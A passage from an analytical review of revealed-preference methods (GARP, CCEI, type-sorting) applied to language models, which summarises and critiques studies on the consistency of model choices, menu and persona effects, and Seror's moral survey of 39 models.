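The rates depend on the sorting procedure. Seror compared placing units one at a time with repeatedly removing the largest consistent group under three tie-breaking rules. Across the four resulting matrices for the simulated consumers, correlations between individual rates ranged from 0.73 to 0.80. Seror concludes that no single rate can be defended as the distance between two households, because no sorting rule is better justified than the others.

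Seror argues in defence that the overall patterns are stable. The leading eigenvectors from one-at-a-time sorting correlated at 0.82 to 0.86 with those from the other rules. The whole matrices had a cosine similarity of about 0.99, where 1 means they are proportional. The cosine similarity is weak evidence, because any two matrices of positive numbers with similar averages will have a high one. If the rates averaged 0.52 with a standard deviation of 0.1, two unrelated sets would have a cosine similarity of about 0.96.

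The grocery results only partly support the defence. In a check on 300 households, co-typing rates were 2.5 to 3.4 percentage points lower for pairs in which both households had a large family or neither did than for other pairs, under all four rules. The effect of old age was 3.4 points under one-at-a-time sorting but at most 0.3 points under the other rules, and the effect of a college education changed sign between rules. An overall pattern can therefore also depend on the sorting rule. A study needs to check each pattern it reports under several rules.

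### One preference per unit

The method assumes that each unit has one fixed preference. Seror notes that if a unit's preferences change, its co-typing rates average over them and may understate the differences between units.

Suppose one shopper made both purchase A and purchase B, a second made only A, and a third made only B. With one choice per draw, the first shopper contributes A half the time and is grouped with the second, and contributes B the other half and is grouped with the third. The second and third never share a type. These rates match the matrix for A, B and C, with the inconsistent shopper in C's place. The matrix therefore cannot distinguish a unit that switches between two conflicting preferences from one whose single choice is compatible with both.

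Drawing two choices separates these cases. Half the time, the inconsistent shopper contributes both A and B, which violate GARP by themselves, so the shopper can't be grouped with anyone. The shopper's co-typing rate with each of the others therefore falls to 0.25, while the buyer of C would stay at 0.5. But a GARP test on the inconsistent shopper's own purchases would have revealed the conflict without subsampling, and neither method shows whether the conflict came from a second preference or from a mistake.

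The assumption of a fixed preference is only roughly right for the grocery shoppers. Four in five of the households that Echenique and colleagues studied violated GARP in their own records. Stable preferences remain plausible, though, because errors in the recorded prices could explain these violations, and the violations were no worse between peak and off-peak seasons than within them.

The question is whether a language model has one fixed preference. Seror compares different models and treats each whole model as one unit, so a model's co-typing rates average over any rankings it switches between. Smaller units within a model, such as separate runs, can reveal several rankings only if each unit contributes enough choices to conflict with those of the others.

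## How consistent are language models' choices in practice?

Language models can pass demanding tests of consistency, and one ranking often fits their choices over hundreds of outcomes. The fit can get much worse when the wording, the set of options or the assigned role changes. A ranking that predicts a model's choices may not predict anything else the model does.

### Budget tasks with GPT-3.5

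Early tests found almost perfectly consistent choices. In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, 100 points to divide between two goods. The pair of goods was either two risky assets, money today and money in a month, money for the chooser and money for a stranger, or meat and tomatoes. For each pair, the researchers ran 100 series of 25 choices at random prices and calculated one CCEI per series. They gave the same tasks to a sample of Americans. The table shows the average CCEI.

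| Task | People | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5, prices reworded | GPT-3.5, list of 11 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0.980 | 0.998 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
| Time | 0.985 | 0.997 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
| Sharing | 0.967 | 0.997 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
| Food | 0.963 | 0.999 | 0.894 | 0.780 |

With the original wording, GPT-3.5 was more consistent than people in all four tasks. The test was hard to pass by luck, since 99.9% of simulated random choosers violated GARP.

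The simple rule of always spending 50 points on each good would have scored even better, though. It satisfies GARP perfectly, because a utility function equal to the product of the two quantities explains every purchase. GPT-3.5 seems to have done more than follow this rule. When one good's relative price doubles, the rule halves the quantity bought relative to the other good, while the preferences that Chen and colleagues fitted to GPT-3.5's choices imply a fall to about a quarter of the earlier ratio.

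The high scores depended on how the prompt stated the prices. When the researchers replaced "1 point = X units" with "Y points = 1 unit", the budgets stayed the same but the average CCEI fell in every task. In the sharing task, GPT-3.5 now tended to buy relatively more of a good when it was more expensive. Scores also fell when the prompt listed 11 bundles from the budget line and asked for the best one. These changes also made people less consistent, but by a smaller amount.

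Chen and colleagues suggest that the model fell back on patterns common in its training text, such as splitting evenly when the prices looked unfamiliar and making all-or-nothing choices when it saw a list. But always splitting evenly would satisfy GARP and produce a perfect score, and so would always spending everything on the same good. The low scores therefore mean that GPT-3.5 did not stick to any one such rule across the 25 questions.

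Each score also covers only one series, so a hundred series could each be consistent and still follow different utility functions. This probably mattered little with the original wording, because the fitted preferences varied far less between series than between people.

### One ranking for hundreds of outcomes

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested a much wider range of choices. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, which included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They asked about each selected pair in both orders and combined the answers into a probability that the model prefers one outcome to the other.

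They then fitted a random utility model that the psychologist Louis Thurstone devised in the 1920s. It gives each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and treats each choice as a comparison of two random draws. The probability of choosing x over y is

Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)] ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, for example, the model picks the better outcome 84% of the time. The majority choice always follows the order of the averages, so this formula cannot produce a cycle in the majority answers. A good fit therefore means that one ranking describes what the model usually picks.

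Larger models chose more consistently. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly sampled triples formed a cycle, compared with 25% for coin flips. If a model had one ranking and made independent errors, a 1% cycle rate would mean that it erred in about 1% of comparisons.

This is the strongest evidence that a language model can have one stable ranking over a broad range of outcomes. But a list this varied contains many easy comparisons, and even a poor ranking rarely produces cycles among outcomes that are far apart. Andrews calls the finding contested, citing a later stress test in which Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar found substantial incoherence. A low cycle rate also doesn't rule out a second ranking that the model uses less often.

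Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the exercise with seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. They fitted a separate ranking for each model in each of four areas: saving people of different religions, saving people of different nationalities, saving animals of different species, and adopting different policies. They used each ranking to predict choices they had left out of the fit. The predictions were right 94.4% of the time on average, compared with the 50% expected if the models chose at random, and at least 88.9% of the time in each of the 28 combinations of model and area.

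Accuracy this high rules out a model with no ranking over these outcomes. It is weaker evidence against a second ranking that agrees with the first on most pairs, or that the model uses only occasionally.

### Do preferred outcomes work as incentives?

Someone who prefers one outcome to another should usually work harder to bring about the preferred one. Zhou and Ackerman tested whether this is true of language models. They asked each model to write an essay, a grant abstract, a report on a technical failure or a translation, and told it that a sponsor would fund an outcome if its text won a competition. Each model wrote one version for an outcome from the top third of its ranking and another for an outcome from the bottom third. Three other language models then judged which version was better without seeing the promised outcomes.

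The text written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the 8,400 comparisons, after excluding ties and weighting the models, tasks and areas equally. The 95% confidence interval runs from 48.7% to 53.6%, so any effect is small. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable effect. Offering a preferred outcome also didn't produce better texts than offering no outcome.

The models could apparently write better than they did, so a limit on their ability is probably not the explanation. When the prompt stressed how important it was to do well, the text won 76.8% of comparisons, and the improvement was reliable in 25 of the 28 combinations. Calling the model "world-class" rather than "skilled" also helped, winning 61.2% of comparisons.

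When winning would have funded something harmful, the models' texts won only 40.5% of comparisons against texts written with no sponsor. This shows that the promised outcome could affect the writing, which counts against another explanation, that the models ignored the outcome because they didn't take the competition seriously. However, the researchers picked causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, so the models may have been showing a learned reluctance to help with harm rather than weighing outcomes.

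The rankings therefore predict how these models answer questions about which outcome is better, but not how well they write to bring that outcome about. Zhou and Ackerman cite a study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences predicted their advice about donations and their refusals, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. Giving advice about donations is much more like choosing between outcomes than writing a better translation is.

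### Risk, cycles and irrelevant options

An overall score can combine several kinds of inconsistency. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, tested them separately. They offered twelve models pairs of investments, each with an expected return and a standard deviation, which measures risk. Each model had to answer with a single token. For seven models with downloadable weights, they read the scores behind the token probabilities, and for the other five they relied mainly on repeated answers.

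All twelve models were more likely to choose an investment that had both a higher return and less risk. A formula with one number for the attitude to risk also described their choices fairly well. With expected return μ and standard deviation σ, both in per cent, it values an investment at

μ − β × (σ² + μ²),

where a larger β means a stronger dislike of risk. The estimates of β ranged from 0.0031 for Alibaba's Qwen 3 8B to 0.0114 for Ministral 3 8B, from the French company Mistral. Take a choice between a 5% return with a standard deviation of 10% and a 10% return with a standard deviation of 30%. Qwen's estimate favours the second investment and Ministral's favours the first.

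The next table shows where the models were less consistent. Transitivity is the share of cases in which a model that picked A over B and B over C also picked A over C. Random choices would score 0.5. The second column measures how evenly a model split its probability between two identical investments, from 0 for always picking the same label to 1 for an even split. For the other tests, the researchers averaged over the possible positions so that favoring one label would not distort the results.

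| Model | Transitivity | Identical options | Irrelevant option | Decisiveness (κ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.983 | 0.001 | 0.322 | 0.632 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.957 | 0.014 | 0.644 | 0.311 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.968 | 0.000 | 0.122 | 1.482 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.994 | 0.088 | 0.824 | 0.098 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.986 | 0.797 | 0.327 | 0.249 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.994 | 0.836 | 0.920 | 0.039 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.000 | 0.269 | 0.763 | 0.162 |
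| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.857 | 0.072 | 0.498 | 0.393 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.503 | 0.284 |
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.009 | 0.301 | 0.381 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.000 | 0.008 | 0.586 | 0.488 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.987 | 0.000 | 0.802 | 1.044 |

Eleven of the twelve models scored at least 0.957 on transitivity. The twelfth, Claude 4.5 Haiku, failed about one case in seven, though some of those failures could come from estimating its probabilities from a limited number of answers.

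The column for irrelevant options tests independence of irrelevant alternatives. Buchanan and Foster added a third investment that was worse than the other two in both return and risk. Nobody should want it, so adding it should not change the odds of choosing the first investment over the second. If the odds change by a factor of f in either direction, the score is 2/(1 + f), so no change gives a score of 1 and a threefold change gives 0.5. Half the models scored about 0.5 or less, so large changes were common.

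A large change in the odds may not change which option a model usually picks. Suppose the third option cuts the odds of choosing A over B to a third of what they were. A model that picked A 90% of the time would still pick it 75% of the time, but one that picked A 60% of the time would now pick it only 33% of the time, and so would usually pick B. Buchanan and Foster therefore conclude that the models' rankings were relatively stable, and that the instability affected choices only when a model was close to indifferent.

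The score also penalises decisive models. If a model goes from picking A 99.99% of the time to 99.9%, its behaviour has barely changed, but its odds have fallen tenfold, which gives a score of only 0.18. The last column of the table shows how strongly each model's log-odds respond to differences in value. Gemma 4 was the most decisive model and had the lowest score for irrelevant options, while Llama 3.1 8B was the least decisive and had the highest. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite doesn't fit this pattern, so decisiveness doesn't fully explain the scores.

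Buchanan and Foster instead point to position habits, saying that models that treated identical options unequally also did worse with irrelevant options. The table gives this little support, since the correlation between the two columns is only about 0.24. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite always favoured one label but was among the least affected by the third option, while Gemma 2 split identical options fairly evenly and was among the most affected.

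The twelve models also answered without reasoning first. Andrews cites Tak and colleagues, who found widespread violations of the standard axioms of choice under risk, but far fewer when models spent more tokens on reasoning. Scores from single-token answers may therefore understate how consistent current reasoning models are.

### Why third options matter for menu tests

If adding a third option changes the odds of choosing one of the original two over the other, the model may be using several rankings. Suppose a model uses the ranking A-C-B half the time and C-B-A the other half. When it chooses between A and B, it picks each half the time. When C is added, it picks A half the time, C half the time and never B. The odds of A over B change even though the rankings and how often the model uses each stay the same.

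This explanation doesn't work if C is worse than both A and B in every ranking the model uses. Adding C then never changes which option ranks first, so a random utility model predicts the same odds between A and B with or without it. Several rankings drawn from a fixed distribution therefore can't explain the changes Buchanan and Foster found, unless some rank the clearly worse investment first. A single ranking with errors can't explain them either, unless the errors depend on the menu. The simplest remaining explanation is that the third option affected how the models compared the first two.

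Tests with larger menus assume that how a model compares A and B does not depend on what else is available. If it does, the model's choices from two menus can contradict each other even though it ranks each menu's options in a stable way. Sorting the choices into types could then make an effect of the menu look like a second preference. Seror's moral survey, which uses menus of 100 options, is open to this problem.

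A researcher can look for menu effects by presenting some of the same comparisons as pairs and by adding clearly worse options to a few menus. These checks matter most for close comparisons, where a small menu effect can reverse the choice.

### Assigned roles and personas

Evidence on whether assigned roles change a model's choices is mixed. When Chen and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to act as a woman, a man, a young child, an elderly person or someone with a particular education or ethnicity, neither its CCEI nor its fitted preferences changed noticeably, so the personas look like one chooser on these budget tasks. People of different ages and backgrounds usually do differ in such experiments.

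In *Economic Rationality under Specialization*, Wen (2025) reports the opposite for professional roles. Wen gave OpenAI's o1-mini similar budget tasks and prompted it to act as a biotechnology expert, an economist or a basic agent with no speciality. The average CCEI was 0.916 for the basic agent, 0.298 for the economist and 0.127 for the biotechnology expert. Wen concludes that specialisation makes an agent less rational.

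These figures are weak evidence for that conclusion. Wen counts 99 GARP violations for the basic agent and 88 for the biotechnology expert, so the expert did slightly better by that measure. A second version of the basic agent had 70. Wen also reports a CCEI of 0.873 for GPT-3.5 and attributes that figure to Chen and colleagues, but their own figures for the standard tasks are all at least 0.997.

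A CCEI of 0.127 is very low. It requires a loop in which, at every step, the agent passed up a bundle that would have cost at most 12.7% of what it spent. Such a score may come from the model misreading the prices or from an error in processing its answers. Even if the figures are right, they show less consistency within a role, which is not evidence that each role has a coherent preference of its own.

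Personas can also describe the person a model is choosing for. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* asked models to pick hotel rooms on behalf of a user, and estimated from their choices how much extra each feature was worth. With no information about the user, GPT-4o's choices implied that access to the hotel club was worth about 1,350 Hong Kong dollars a night. This rose to about 12,700 when the prompt described a business traveller whose company was paying for everything, and fell to 160 when it described a student on a tight budget. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the cheaper room every time for the student.

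Earlier choices had a similar effect. After three examples of the user picking the more expensive room, the estimated value of club access was 6 to 10 times as high as without examples, depending on the model.

A good assistant should choose different rooms for a student and for someone with an expense account, so these large shifts aren't evidence of conflicting preferences. One utility function can explain both sets of choices if it covers the user as well as the room, for example by rewarding giving people what they would want. The figures for the business traveller are extreme because the estimate divides the weight on a feature by the weight on price, which is small when someone else is paying.

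Another effect in the same study is harder to defend. For Llama 3.3 70B, the estimated value of club access fell from about 1,870 to 860 Hong Kong dollars when the prompt no longer mentioned the club's breakfast and evening cocktails. Some of this fall is reasonable, because the longer description gave the model more reason to value the club. But according to the study, hotels could exploit such a tendency by describing a feature at length.

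### The wording of moral dilemmas

Small edits to a prompt may affect a model's choices less than they appear to. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, gave models 2,939 personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Superficial edits to the text changed 7.5% of the models' judgments. But their judgments also changed 4% to 13% of the time when they were given the same text again, so most of the changes that followed edits could be random variation.

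Changing the point of view had a larger effect. When the researchers retold the same conflict in a different voice or from a more neutral stance, 24.3% of judgments changed. In 37.9% of the dilemmas, the judgment stayed the same after superficial edits but changed with the point of view. Random variation of the usual size cannot account for this.

van Nuenen and Sachdeva suggest that the models treat the narrator's perspective as a clue about the social situation. That could be sensible, since someone who describes their own quarrel may leave out facts that count against them. On this reading, the two versions are different questions, and a model can answer them differently without contradicting itself.

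The claim that a model has one utility function is testable only if researchers decide in advance which changes to a prompt should make no difference. Otherwise, a defender of the claim could explain any effect of wording by counting each version of a prompt as a separate option. No option would then appear twice, so no set of answers could form a cycle and the claim would rule nothing out. The decision is easy when a prompt states the same price in another way, but hard when it changes the narrator of a moral conflict.

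### Training a model to be consistent

Developers can try to train a stable preference into a model directly. Buchanan and Foster did this with Llama 3.1 8B by picking a target value of β, calculating the odds it implied for each pair of investments, and training the model to reproduce those odds. They used two targets, one almost risk-neutral and the other more risk-averse. In each case, the trained model's choices closely matched the target, so the same model can acquire quite different preferences over investments depending on the target.

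Such training may not carry over to other situations. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's attempts to shape Claude's character have often changed the model's behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a general observation by the company's interpretability team, not a revealed-preference result. If it is right, a model could pass every test in the contexts its training covered but follow a different ranking elsewhere.

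Andrews proposes using GARP as a training signal. The developer would generate artificial budget problems, collect the model's choices, and penalise it by 1 − CCEI. Nobody would have to label any choice as right or wrong. Andrews suggests putting the same problem in several different wordings and testing all the answers together, so that the penalty also covers the kind of inconsistency that GPT-3.5 showed when the prices were reworded. A second model could search for problems that the first is likely to get wrong. Andrews does not report any training with this penalty.

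The penalty alone would not teach a model to value sensible things. A model could reduce the penalty to zero by always spending half its budget on each good, even if one of the goods were poison. Andrews therefore intends the penalty to supplement other training. Because the test would apply only within a fixed role, a model could also avoid the penalty by following one utility function as a shopper and an incompatible one as an investor. Training with the penalty would therefore permit several coherent types and might even make them more sharply defined.

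Aguiar and Kashaev (2026), in *GARP-EFM*, used GARP to train a model to predict people's choices. The model, Amazon's Chronos-2, forecasts series of numbers and is not a language model. They trained it on purchases by 50,000 artificial consumers, setting aside a fifth of them for checking. To create each consumer, they drew spending shares at random and kept a purchase only if it didn't violate GARP together with the earlier ones. This let them produce consistent records without choosing a formula for the utility function.

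They then tested the forecasts on 154 people who had each made 50 choices among three assets. The model saw a person's first 35 choices and predicted later ones. Training on artificial consumers reduced its error by 31% for the next choice and by 17% to 18% over the next 5, 10 or 15 choices. Only 20 of the 154 people satisfied GARP, so the training helped predict the choices even of people who were not fully consistent. The baseline was the same model before this training, so some of the gain may come from learning how prices and budgets work in general.

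Aguiar and Kashaev prefer this method to Andrews's proposed penalty, partly because the CCEI can depend heavily on the design of the test. But better forecasts of human purchases don't show that the forecasting model has preferences. It learned how consistent choosers behave. A language model could also learn this from examples and imitate a consistent chooser when a prompt resembles a budget task.

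If training has made a model's choices consistent, the model has a preference over the choices it was trained on, in the as-if sense that one utility function explains them. But passing the same kind of test afterwards is weak evidence of a broader preference, because the training rewarded that result. Choices unlike those in training would be better evidence, such as whether a model trained to be cautious about investment risk also became more careful when planning a journey.

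## Do different language models fall into the same preference types?

Two language models can each be consistent and still disagree. To test whether they could share a ranking, a researcher can pool their choices and sort the models into types. Seror did this in the moral survey mentioned earlier, in which 39 models were given the same questions in October 2024. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, all now several generations old, so the results may not hold for current models.

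### A survey with prices

Each model rated its agreement with five statements from 0 to 5. According to the statements, it is morally acceptable to:

- withhold the truth to spare someone emotional harm
- let machines make morally significant decisions alone if they are more efficient
- use personal data without consent if society benefits significantly
- risk harming a few people to save many
- restrict individual autonomy for the sake of overall welfare

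A single set of ratings can't be inconsistent, so Seror's Priced Survey Methodology repeats the questionnaire under different budgets, with a price on each point of agreement. In one round, each point might use 2 units of the budget for the first statement and 1 for the others, and the five ratings together must use exactly 12. Ratings of 3, 2, 2, 1 and 1 would meet this requirement. A higher rating for the first statement would require lower ratings for the others.

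Shoppers are assumed to prefer more of a good, but a model's ideal rating of a statement might be 2 or 3 on the scale from 0 to 5. Seror therefore measures the cost of an answer from different corners of the space of possible answers, where each rating is either 0 or 5. Agreement is priced when every rating starts at 0, and disagreement is priced when every rating starts at 5. From the other corners, agreement with some statements and disagreement with the rest are priced. Five statements give 32 corners, and Seror uses five price lists for each corner, for a total of 160 rounds.

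GARP applies to these choices if the model's ideal answer always costs more than 12. Suppose some answer x costs less than 12. The straight line from x to the ideal passes through a point that costs exactly 12. If utility is concave, it never falls along this line, so the point is at least as good as x. The model's choice is the best answer that costs 12, so it is at least as good as this point, and therefore at least as good as x.

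To keep the ideal unaffordable, Seror first asked each model for its ratings without a budget, and switched to the opposite corner whenever those ratings would have cost 12 or less. This works only if the stated ratings are close to the ones that guide the model's later choices. Otherwise, the ideal may be affordable in some rounds, and the test could count consistent choices as violations.

*Concave Rationalization with an Ideal Point* (Seror, 2024) shows how to test such choices without relying on the stated answer. The test assumes that utility is concave and that it rises as each rating moves towards its ideal. The second assumption is needed because a constant utility function is concave and consistent with any choices.

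Suppose a person rates her agreement with two statements from 0 to 10, and more agreement with either one uses up more of a fixed budget. If she chooses 3 and 6, her ideal ratings can't be 8 and 2, because she could have raised the first rating and lowered the second, bringing both closer to her ideal. Her ideal ratings must both be at or above the ones she chose, or both at or below them.

In another round, disagreeing with the first statement and agreeing with the second use up her budget, and she chooses ratings of 6 and 3. On this budget the two ratings rise and fall together, so her ideal can't be higher than her choice on both statements or lower on both. After these two rounds, her ideal must be either between 3 and 6 on the first statement and at least 6 on the second, or at most 3 on the first and between 3 and 6 on the second. Further rounds narrow this down.

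Seror tried the method on 469 French people after the 2024 European election, with two statements about which groups policy should support and 19 budgets each. On average, a single ideal point could explain 82% of a person's rounds. For the median person, the ideal points that explained the most rounds covered less than 1% of the possible answers.

Seror reports that random answers were never fully consistent, and takes this to confirm that the survey reliably distinguishes random behaviour from optimising. But only 6% of the respondents were fully consistent, so a more useful benchmark would be the average share of rounds that an ideal point can explain when the answers are random. Seror does not give this figure.

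The French study measures consistency with the Houtman–Maks index. Seror argues that the CCEI does not apply to these surveys, because budgets measured from different corners have no common point to shrink towards. The study of language models does use the CCEI, shrinking each budget towards its own corner. The resulting scores are hard to interpret, but they can still be compared with the scores of random answers to the same menus.

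### Seven of 39 models beat random answers

Each prompt listed 100 answers, chosen at random from those that used up the budget, and the model had to pick one by number. At the prices in the example above, 521 answers cost exactly 12, so the menu contained the model's favourite only about 19% of the time. A model with a perfectly stable preference could therefore fail the test, and Seror treats the scores as a likely lower bound on consistency. Some models also wrote that their pick was random, and several always chose the first option, which amounts to choosing at random because each menu was a fresh random selection.

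The CCEI scores ranged from 0.167 to 0.417, far below the scores near 1 that GPT-3.5 achieved when dividing points between two goods. Several models scored 0.385 or 0.400, which doesn't fit the published design. With whole-number prices and ratings, every score should be a multiple of 1/12, or of 1/18 if switching corners left the menu unchanged. The answers on the menus must therefore have varied more in cost than the description suggests.

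For each model, Seror generated 1,000 records of random choices from the menus it was given. Seven models' scores were high enough to reject random choice at the 5% level.

| Model | CCEI | Random records scoring at least as high |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash (experimental) | 0.417 | 0.6% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.400 | 0.8% |
| GPT-4 (January 2024 preview) | 0.400 | 2.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.389 | 3.5% |
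| Qwen 1.5 110B | 0.385 | 4.1% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.333 | 4.5% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.385 | 4.9% |

If all 39 models had chosen at random, about two would have passed by luck. The probability of seven or more passes would have been about 0.3%, assuming the results were independent. So at least some models were probably not choosing at random, but we can't tell which, because a standard correction for 39 tests would require a p-value below 0.13% for any single model, and the lowest is 0.6%.

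Seror emphasises that every provider had at least one model that passed. But four of the five providers had only one, and any one of those passes could be due to chance.

Five models, including the standard version of GPT-4, did unusually badly. For each, more than 96% of random records scored at least as high. Five is also more than the two or so we would expect by chance, although ties between scores make the excess less certain. A model could do worse than random if it followed a rule that conflicts with the test's assumptions, for example if its ideal answer was available in many rounds.

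Neither size nor family predicts which models passed. The small Llama 3.2 1B passed, but the much larger Llama 3.1 405B did not, since 88% of random records scored at least as high as it did. One version of Gemini 1.5 Flash had the best result, and another was among the five models that did unusually badly.

Seror also estimated the seven models' ideal ratings, using a utility function that falls with the squared distance from the ideal. All 35 estimates lie between 2.2 and 3.06, near the midpoint of 2.5, and Seror describes these moral stances as close to neutral. But random answers would also produce estimates near 2.5 if the budgets come equally from every corner, because the design then treats high and low ratings symmetrically.

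The formula may also pull estimates towards the middle. Llama 3.2 1B rated all five statements 0 when it had no budget, but its estimated ideals run from 2.2 to 2.8. Seror suggests that the model may have censored itself in its first answers. In the French survey, which used the same formula, 14% of people gave the highest rating to the first statement and 17% to the second, yet almost none of the estimated ideals were at the end of a scale. Seror attributes this partly to the formula, because when answers change from round to round, an ideal away from the ends can fit them better.

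### Is there a shared moral core?

Seror then sorted the seven models into types 500 times, each time using a sample of 20 rounds from each model, with no round used for more than one model. The procedure repeatedly removed the largest consistent group. The table shows how often each pair of models fell into the same type.

| | GPT-4 | Claude 3 | Mixtral | Llama 3.2 | Llama 3 | Gemini 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
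| Claude 3 | 36% | | | | | |
| Mixtral | 35% | 41% | | | | |
| Llama 3.2 | 24% | 25% | 31% | | | |
| Llama 3 | 34% | 36% | 30% | 24% | | |
| Gemini 1.5 | 42% | 48% | 37% | 26% | 37% | |
| Qwen 1.5 | 40% | 48% | 38% | 27% | 35% | 48% |

The 21 rates in the table average 35%, with a standard deviation of 7 percentage points. Seror gives an average of about 30% and a standard deviation of 14 points, but values between 24% and 48% that average 30% can have a standard deviation of at most √(6 × 18), or about 10 points. We get Seror's figures if we count each model's rate with itself as zero and use all 49 cells of the full matrix.

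This error affects how Seror interprets the results. Seror links two models if their rate is above a threshold, and uses 30% as a natural benchmark because he reports it as the average. His description of the resulting network doesn't match the matrix either. He says Llama 3 70B keeps links to only two models at this threshold, but the matrix shows a rate of at least 30% with five models.

Seror concludes from these rates that the models "share a core moral structure", arguing that they all belong to the same type in about a quarter of the draws. But the rates are for pairs of models, and they don't show that all seven ever shared a type. If each draw split six models at random into two groups of three, every pair would share a type 40% of the time, but no more than three models would ever share one. Pairs among the six models other than Llama 3.2 1B average 39%. The lowest rate for any pair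 is 24%, so all seven models shared a type in at most 24% of draws, and possibly in none.

The sorting also used a very loose test. Seror set the tolerance at 0.333, the lowest CCEI among the seven models, so that each model would be consistent by itself. This shrinks a budget of 12 to 4, and a choice counts as preferred only to answers that cost 4 or less. At the prices in the example above, 2,433 answers cost 12 or less but only 86 cost 4 or less, so the tolerance removes about 96% of the possible comparisons. Even shrinking the grocery budgets by 10%, with five months of purchases per household, raised the average co-typing rate from 4% to 28%.

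Seror reports no random benchmark for the language models' co-typing rates, but the consistency test provides a rough one. GPT-4o scored exactly 0.333, and 30% of the random 160-choice records from its menus scored at least as high, so they pass the test at this tolerance.

Each draw pooled 140 choices, all from different rounds. If seven random choosers had made these choices from GPT-4o's menus, the pool would be like one random record with 20 choices missing. Removing choices can't create a violation, so all seven random choosers would share a type in at least 30% of draws. Four other models outside the group of seven also scored 0.333, and the same calculation for their menus gives 21% to 29%.

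These figures are minimums, because random choosers would also share types in draws where only some of them fitted together. Random answers could easily produce co-typing rates of 24% to 48%, so these rates are not evidence of a shared moral core. Seror's simulation of random choosers on shopping budgets produced a similar range of rates.

The calculation is rough because the menus and corners differed between models. Only 4.5% of random records from Llama 3.2 1B's menus scored 0.333 or more, perhaps because its initial ratings of 0 made Seror switch corners in many rounds. A proper benchmark would draw random answers from the seven models' own menus and sort them the same way.

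The gap between pairs, from 24% to 48%, is too large to come from using only 500 draws. Five of the other six models have their lowest rate when paired with Llama 3.2 1B. Seror suggests that the Llama models differ from the others in their training data or in how developers aligned them.

But Llama 3.2 1B also had the lowest consistency score. Across the seven models, the correlation between a model's CCEI and its average co-typing rate is about 0.86, although this one model accounts for much of it. A low rate may therefore reflect choices that are hard to fit with any other model's, rather than unusual values. Seror later found that individual rates also depend on the sorting rule, and the study of language models reports only one rule.

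Even if a better benchmark confirmed that the models are similar, the similarity might come from overlapping training text. Seror accepts this explanation and also warns that models are sensitive to prompt wording, and that a model that looks principled in a survey may break its stated norms when the stakes are high or the situation is ambiguous.

### Why the study can't find several types within a model

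The study sorts whole models into types, so it can separate Claude from Llama but can't put some of Claude's answers in one type and the rest in another. This limitation is made worse because Seror sorted only the seven models that passed the consistency test. A model that answered half the rounds from one ranking and half from a conflicting one would have a lower CCEI and be more likely to fail. Some of the other 32 models may have been switching between coherent rankings while others chose at random, and we can't tell which from their scores.

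The seven passes also don't show that each of those models had a single ranking. Their scores of 0.333 to 0.417 are compatible with a second ranking or frequent errors. Each model gave only one usable answer per round, so the data don't show whether it would have chosen the same option again.

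## How can several rankings be told apart from one ranking with noise?

Asking a model the same question many times gives a probability for each choice. Let P(A,B) be the probability that the model picks A over B, so P(B,A) = 1 − P(A,B). Some combinations of these probabilities can't come from one ranking with errors, and others can't come from switching between several rankings, but many could come from either.

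### What one noisy ranking predicts

If a model picks A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, it should pick A over C at least half the time. Psychologists call this weak stochastic transitivity. It holds for every triple exactly when some ranking, possibly with ties, agrees with the majority answer on every pair, so it is the earlier no-cycle condition applied to majority answers. It doesn't restrict how large the majorities are.

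Strong stochastic transitivity requires P(A,C) to be at least as large as the larger of P(A,B) and P(B,C). The idea is that A is further above C than above B, so the model should mix up A and C less often. Moderate stochastic transitivity requires P(A,C) to be at least as large as the smaller of the two. *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* uses the weak, moderate and strong versions to classify how worms choose between odours.

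Most studies assume a formula as well. In the Bradley–Terry model, each option has a score θ, and

P(A,B) = e^θ(A) / [e^θ(A) + e^θ(B)].

The odds then multiply along a chain. If the odds are 3 to 1 for A over B and 3 to 1 for B over C, they are 9 to 1 for A over C, so choice probabilities of 75% and 75% imply one of 90%. Thurstone's model, which Mazeika and colleagues fitted to language models, implies 91% if all options are equally noisy. With equal noise, both formulas satisfy strong transitivity, because the probability rises with the gap between two options, and the gap between A and C is the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C.

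### What several rankings predict

A random utility model draws a ranking from a fixed distribution for each choice. No single ranking can put A above B, B above C and C above A, so each ranking agrees with at most two of these three preferences. Averaging over the rankings gives

P(A,B) + P(B,C) + P(C,A) ≤ 2.

Replacing P(C,A) with 1 − P(A,C) gives the usual form, P(A,B) + P(B,C) − P(A,C) ≤ 1, known as the triangle inequality.

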